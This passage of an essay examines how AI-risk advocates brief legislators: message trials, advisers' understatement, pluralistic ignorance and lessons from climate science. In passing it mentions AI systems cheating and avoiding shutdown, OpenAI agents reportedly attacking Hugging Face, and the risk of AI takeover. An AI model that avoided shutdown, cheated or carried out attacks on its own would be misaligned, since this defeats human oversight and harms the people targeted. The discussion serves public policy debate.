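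Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested willingness to act. In March 2026 it randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. These are some of the scores for how far each harm moved people, as given in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*:

| Harm people read about | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
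| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores are an index, not percentages of people, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which suggests that their answers were sincere. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to study how campaigners could turn public concern into action.

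CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary of a 2025 paper by Trippenbach and colleagues, suggests that such results occur partly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see nothing in extinction that relates to their own lives.

This seems to contradict the polls in which most people agree with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. In a July 2023 poll of American voters that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed with it. But people can agree with a statement when asked, rank it last among their worries, and do nothing about it. The same may be true of some of ControlAI's signatories.

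The trial is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build a mass movement on extinction alone, but less of a problem for an adviser who wants a senator to understand the danger. Even the founder who recommends leading with nearer harms makes an exception for ControlAI's work with parliamentarians. Legislators have a duty to consider threats that voters would rather not think about, so the best message for legislators may differ from the best one for the public. But legislators also listen to voters, and they have less reason to act on an adviser's warning if no voters ever mention extinction.

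### Bold allies and outspoken scientists

tlevin's fear that a radical demand discredits a modest one has a literature of its own, though not about AI. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one on the animal rights movement and one on the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical one in the same movement. When the radicals used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group *more*, apparently because it looked reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't produce this gain.

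Asking politely for a worldwide halt is a radical agenda without radical tactics, so the experiments give little support to the hope that such a call will make a testing bill look moderate. They don't give much support to the fear that it will hurt the bill either, since even vandalism by a radical group didn't reduce support for the moderate one. The participants were also comparing two separate groups, so an adviser who asks for a testing bill and mentions a halt in the same meeting can't benefit from that contrast.

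Evidence from real protests is weaker. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* studied British public opinion and found that reading one article about a protest had a small effect. The study didn't test whether moderate groups gained.

An insider may also fear for her reputation as an impartial expert. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy makes a scientist less credible by showing 1,235 Americans a post by an invented climate scientist. Depending on the version, he reported a finding, urged action in general terms, or backed a particular policy. People found him about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a whole didn't differ noticeably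 between the versions.

If the same holds for AI, calling the danger grave does little harm to an expert's credibility, and endorsing an unpopular remedy may do more. An adviser would then keep more credibility by giving a senator her full estimate of the risk and saying less about halting AI development. However, Kotcher's participants judged a stranger from one post, so the result may not apply to a senator's staff, who deal with the same adviser for years and know who funds her think tank.

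### AI progress as a rival explanation

Shlegeris has a different explanation for why politicians have become more receptive. In a 2025 argument with Soares, he said that opinion in Washington had shifted "almost entirely as a result of AI capabilities getting better". If he is right, lawmakers were becoming more worried anyway, and anyone talking to them at the time would have seen encouraging results, whether or not they spoke bluntly.

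ControlAI's own figures suggest that lawmakers became more likely to sign, but they don't show why. About one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez met by mid-May 2025 signed, but the rate for the whole campaign a year later was 48.5%. If the two figures count the same thing, well over half of the lawmakers ControlAI met after that May must have signed. The rise could be due to its advisers having more practice and a longer list of supporters to show, or to the great improvement in AI systems over that period.

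Soares replied to Shlegeris that he had been getting a good reception from congressional staff since the summer of 2023, early enough to encourage him to start the book. The dinner at which an official raised superintelligence took place in late 2024, before OpenAI's o3 model and before the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington. He agreed that the conversation changed markedly after DeepSeek, but said officials had already been surprisingly receptive. He also thought that stories of AI systems cheating or avoiding shutdown had mattered at least as much as growing capabilities, and that people who spoke bluntly had spent years telling Congress those stories.

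The early meetings are his best evidence, since later AI progress can't explain a good reception in 2023. But GPT-4 had come out that March, and he has no evidence of how the same staffers would have received a visitor with a milder message.

Public opinion hasn't simply followed AI progress. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. In Britain, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 adults surveyed in June 2026 said they deliberately limit their use of AI. Their main reasons were privacy and security, so the survey isn't good evidence that people fear AI's growing abilities. Shlegeris was talking about Washington, though, and politicians may react more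 to particular incidents.

Policymakers reacted to a plain warning in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions, and Senator Sanders was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Lawmakers were already uneasy before the attack. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable in April at which members' worries ranged from pornographic fakes to military AI that might refuse to use lethal force.

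The two explanations can also work together. A senator who has never heard of loss of control may see the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary security failure, while one who heard a plain warning the year before may recognize it as what the adviser described. Warnings would then seem to do nothing for a long time before mattering a great deal, and counting signatures after each meeting would miss this delayed effect.

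### A trial that could separate them

A campaign that already holds hundreds of briefings could run the missing experiment. It would invite every lawmaker with the same neutral letter, so that the topic didn't affect who accepted. It would then randomly assign each lawmaker to a plain warning about extinction and loss of control, a briefing on nearer dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, or a six-month wait for a briefing. Every meeting would last the same time and end with the same request, perhaps to support binding rules for the most powerful systems. All the lawmakers would be exposed to the same AI news, so AI progress couldn't explain a difference between the two briefings. Any change among those still waiting would roughly measure the effect of the news alone.

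The researchers should keep tracking the lawmakers after the meeting, because signing something takes little effort. They could count speeches, amendments and votes over the following year. To test tlevin's worry, they could send every lawmaker a second visitor a month later, from another organisation, to seek support for a modest testing bill. If those who had heard about extinction were less willing to back it, the plain warning would have done the damage he fears.

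It would be hard to include enough lawmakers in a trial. If ControlAI had split its 160 or so meetings evenly between two messages, it could have reliably detected only a gap of about 22 percentage points or more in how many lawmakers signed. Polling legislators is quicker, and *Persuasion with Precision* (Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd, 2026) polled 102 MPs about AI. But splitting a sample of that size in half would reveal only a gap of about 28 points or more. To be large enough, a trial would probably have to include legislative staff or local councillors, or run in several countries.

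A trial comparing briefings about superintelligence with briefings about bioweapons would need advisers whose main worry really is bioweapons to give the second kind. ControlAI's advisers think that superintelligence threatens everyone, so if they gave a bioweapons briefing and left that out, they would be misleading lawmakers to test whether that persuades them. But with separate advisers, lawmakers would hear different people as well as different messages, and only a trial with many advisers on each side could separate the two effects.

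## What understatement costs in trust and shared knowledge

Even a well-run trial of briefings would miss some of the harm from understatement, because that harm occurs after the meeting or to people who weren't there. A legislator who learns what an adviser left out may stop trusting the adviser's colleagues as well. If enough advisers soften their stated views, nobody, including the advisers, can tell what experts as a group believe.

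### Friends who ask you not to mention them

In late 2023 Oliver Habryka discussed Leahy and Alfour's post with Olivia Jimenez, who had worked at Leahy's company for about half a year before moving to Washington. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Jimenez said she was often tempted to mention AI takeover briefly and move on to terrorists and bioweapons. She had heard secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they brought up extinction, and she found the subject slow to explain because so many steps separate a takeover from the policy an official is considering. She still accepted that people like her were "systematically misleading people" about how worried they were.

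Habryka sympathised with anyone who skips a long explanation, but objected to people hiding whom they know. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and time, provides much of the money for AI safety. Habryka said he had often heard that its members in Washington recruited each other into important policy jobs, asked the recruits to keep quiet about how close they were, and punished people who talked. Jimenez recalled that a few people in AI governance, none of them in Washington, had told her they would play down their friendship with her if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same. She would then have to mislead people for them or seem disloyal for being honest.

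Habryka accepts some secrets. He would help dissidents under a dictatorship, or gay people in a hostile society, hide from people who would treat them unreasonably. But he doesn't think people can justify secrecy just by believing that others' suspicions are mistaken. He thought the effective altruism movement had lost the benefit of the doubt when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in a huge fraud. Bankman-Fried had been very successful at influencing regulation, and Habryka couldn't clearly distinguish his methods from those other effective altruists were using.

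He feared that officials would one day notice how much power a close-knit group with a shared ideology had gained in government. Unable to tell who belonged to it, they would decide that "paranoia is really the only option". He expected a reaction like McCarthyism, and thought it would come suddenly because people who hide a network also hide the trouble it causes. Such a reaction would also hurt people who had hidden nothing, since officials would have to suspect everyone who resembled the group's members.

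Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't fully forgive deception. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play a money game with a partner who betrayed their trust. Players trusted the partner again after several rounds of good behavior, but if the partner had also deceived them, their trust never fully recovered, even after an apology. However, the study involved strangers in a laboratory, and the deception was an outright false promise.

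A senator relies on an adviser to tell him what he doesn't know, so an adviser who understates AI risk can lose his trust. One reader of the dialogue doubted that there was much trust to lose, since people in politics rarely assume good faith. The AI industry's campaigning supports this doubt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), a political fund backed by AI investors planned advertisements about subjects such as immigration that might not mention AI. However, voters already expect advertisements to be selling something, so this is weaker evidence about how senators see their advisers.

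Another reader recommended the "onion test", under which a speaker needn't emphasise her strangest beliefs, but a listener who later learned everything she thinks shouldn't be surprised. The adviser's bioweapons answer fails this test, though she passes it when she tells the senator that the testing bill is the best one with a chance of becoming law and that she would like a good deal more.

The dialogue is weak evidence of how common such concealment is, because both speakers were repeating private conversations. Habryka also accused the critics' own company, Leahy's Conjecture, of trying to get critical comments about OpenAI deleted from LessWrong to protect its relations with AI companies. Jimenez had heard a somewhat different story from Conjecture.

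### What reporters found

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico on 13 October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

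Two ethics specialists objected. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement looked like an attempt to mask the fellows' ties, and wanted full disclosure. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called it a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. The organisations denied doing anything improper:

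| Organisation | What drew criticism | Its reply |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Paying for congressional staff | It took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows |
| Horizon | Fellows helping to write AI policy | It pursues no policy goals and doesn't screen for belief in long-term risks |
| RAND | A researcher asked people to keep his licensing proposal off the public internet | The proposal wasn't final, and funders can't influence RAND's findings |
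| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Almost all its money came from Open Philanthropy | It chooses its own research and recommendations |
| Center for a New American Security | Several Open Philanthropy grants, one for a researcher who later backed licensing | It takes no institutional positions |

Some of the replies left questions open. Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it didn't expect any particular worldview. Horizon's director didn't answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

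Much of what Bordelon reported was already public. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and the fellow's biography there mentioned the OpenAI job. Private money has paid for congressional fellows for years. TechCongress, a nonprofit modelled on a programme for health professionals, has placed 140 technology experts, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Yet Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". People don't see information on a website if they don't know to look for it, and when a reporter tells them about it, the organisation seems to have been hiding it.

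The critics Bordelon quoted mostly worried about exaggeration. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the movement's warnings bordered on fearmongering. One RAND researcher had testified to senators about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony underscored his fright. The complaint was that these insiders hid their ties while stating their fears. The article supports Habryka's worry about affiliations much better than Leahy and Alfour's charge about beliefs.

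It also did less damage than he feared. Jimenez thought the coverage had so far blocked very little of the work, and she wished people had disclosed their ties before a reporter did. About two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Offices had evidently kept accepting fellows. But the suspicion had lasted too. The newspaper still presented the connection as a revelation and repeated Stretton's accusation.

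### The attacks of September 2026

Something closer to Habryka's fear happened in September 2026. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The Trump adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that a memo circulating in the White House called effective altruism sectarian and globalist. Criticism also came from the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

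But officials were reacting to industry leaders who had just called publicly for slower AI development, not to the discovery of hidden staff. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, treats the campaign as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turned into law. So the episode partly supports the insiders who had always expected open warnings to provoke hostility. On the other hand, the movement's members had spent years distancing themselves from it, which made it easier for its enemies to describe it as a conspiracy.

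The attacks may not have worked. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. In November Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told a reporter he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Jimenez had wondered in 2023 what would happen if the movement's best-known members defended it openly and listed its good and bad points.

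### Ten advisers and one voice

Understatement can do harm even if nobody finds out. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for when many people hide the same view because each thinks the others don't share it. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were, on average, less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was.

Suppose a legislator has ten advisers on AI, and seven of them privately favour an indefinite global halt to frontier development, but only one says so. The legislator concludes that one adviser in ten wants a halt. Each of the six who stayed silent counts herself and the one who spoke, and concludes that two in ten do.

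Suppose also that each of the six would speak up if she believed at least four of the ten agreed, counting herself. Each thinks only two agree, so all six keep quiet and their counts stay at two. If one of the six spoke anyway, the others would count three and still say nothing. If two spoke on the same day, the remaining four would count four and join them. The legislator would then hear from seven people, though nobody had changed their mind.

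The harm is hard for any one speaker to see. An adviser who speaks alone raises the legislator's count of supporters from one to two, which will hardly change what he does, and she may lose her access. She can reasonably conclude that her silence makes little difference. But when six people reason this way, they hide a majority from him. He can't correct for this, because he can't tell whether the one voice he hears is a lone supporter who always speaks or one of seven who rarely do.

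Leahy and Alfour complained that people kept telling them they were in the minority. If those people were judging by how many others spoke up, they would have said this whether or not it was true. The complaint is therefore as consistent with pluralistic ignorance as with a real minority. Researchers could distinguish the two by anonymously asking insiders whether they favour a halt and what share of their colleagues they think do. The February 2026 summit survey included neither question.

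Habryka's account of the years before 2023 resembles the case of the ten advisers. He said that people in AI governance had been the loudest in urging others not to discuss extinction in public, for fear of looking like clowns. After FTX collapsed, some people stopped listening to them and published the open letters of 2023, which he credits with moving policy. He guessed this could have happened at least a year earlier. Jimenez wasn't convinced that anyone could have warned loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. Habryka admitted that she might be right, and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 might explain the whole change.

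Any losing side can tell itself that many people secretly agree with it. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, named three Republican senators who had pushed for action on AI and guessed that many more were "quietly sympathetic". He may be right, but a senator who is quietly sympathetic looks the same as one who is indifferent. Pluralistic ignorance can also hide opposition to action on AI. At a gathering where most people fear extinction, the three advisers who oppose a halt may keep quiet.

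### Reticence in climate science

Climate scientists have studied whether their own field sounds too calm. James Hansen, who then ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, argued in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) that professional caution was stopping scientists from warning the public about melting ice sheets. When he testified in a lawsuit that carmakers brought against California's emissions rules, a lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen couldn't think of one, although glaciologists had told him privately that they were deeply concerned. Like the legislator with ten advisers, the lawyer was counting the experts who spoke up.

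Hansen thought scientists reward caution. In 1978 John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen remembered that the colleagues who called Mercer alarmist had seemed more authoritative than he did.

In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues reviewed studies that compared earlier predictions with what later happened. They concluded that scientists had more often predicted too little change than too much. For example, sea level rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had projected less than 2. Brysse and her colleagues attributed this pattern partly to scientific norms of restraint and dispassion, which make a dramatic result seem suspect even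 when it is correct.

Later IPCC reports have partly supported them. For its highest-emissions scenario, the IPCC projected in 2007 a sea-level rise of 26 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out possible rapid changes in ice flow because scientists didn't understand them well enough. In 2013 it projected 52 to 98 centimetres by 2100. In 2021 it projected 63 to 101 centimetres and added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres.

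Climate scientists seem to have been too cautious mainly about processes they understood poorly, such as the collapse of ice sheets. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Once they allowed for differences between projected and actual emissions and other influences, 14 matched the observed warming. Even for sea level, Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf (2025) found that the IPCC's middle projection from 1996 came within about a centimetre of the rise over the next 30 years, although it had underestimated the contribution from ice sheets.

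That should interest people who study AI risk, since nobody understands loss of control well. But the comparison fails in an important way, because Brysse and colleagues checked scientists' predictions against outcomes, not against what the scientists privately believed. Most of the caution they found may therefore have been sincere. The closest parallel to understatement is Hansen's story about the glaciologists, which rests on his memory of private conversations.

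Climate scientists can also learn from their errors, because satellite measurements of sea level show within a few decades whether a projection was too low. There are no past AI takeovers to compare with an adviser's 25% estimate. If AI specialists are erring on the side of least drama, they won't be able to measure by how much until it's too late to matter.

### When the warning is wrong

Bold warnings can also turn out to be wrong. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge sea ice specialist, predicted in 2012 that the Arctic would lose its summer ice by 2015 or 2016, but it didn't. Hansen had illustrated his argument by supposing that ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every decade, which comes to about five metres by the end of the century. He said he couldn't prove the doubling time, and satellites haven't shown ice loss growing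 nearly that fast since.

Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in places with higher false-alarm rates. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between places. Residents had apparently learned to ignore the warnings.

The more confident an adviser's warning was, the more trust she should lose if the catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose a senator thinks an adviser is equally likely to be accurate or to be an alarmist about a danger whose real chance is 1%. She tells him there is a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and none happens. He should then lower his probability that she was accurate from 50% to about 43%. If she had said 90%, he should lower it to about 9%. Real senators are probably less forgiving, because they may remember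 that she predicted a catastrophe and forget the number. So an adviser who believes the chance is 25% loses trust if she rounds it up to sound urgent or down to sound sensible.

An extinction warning also can't earn an adviser credit by coming true, as a tornado warning can, because nobody would be left to give it. Anyone who checks will find that the catastrophe hasn't happened. She can build a record only through smaller forecasts that come due sooner. Kokotajlo gave the Senate one such forecast, putting even odds on automated AI research by the end of 2028. If it doesn't come true, a careful listener will hold it against him only a little, because of those odds.
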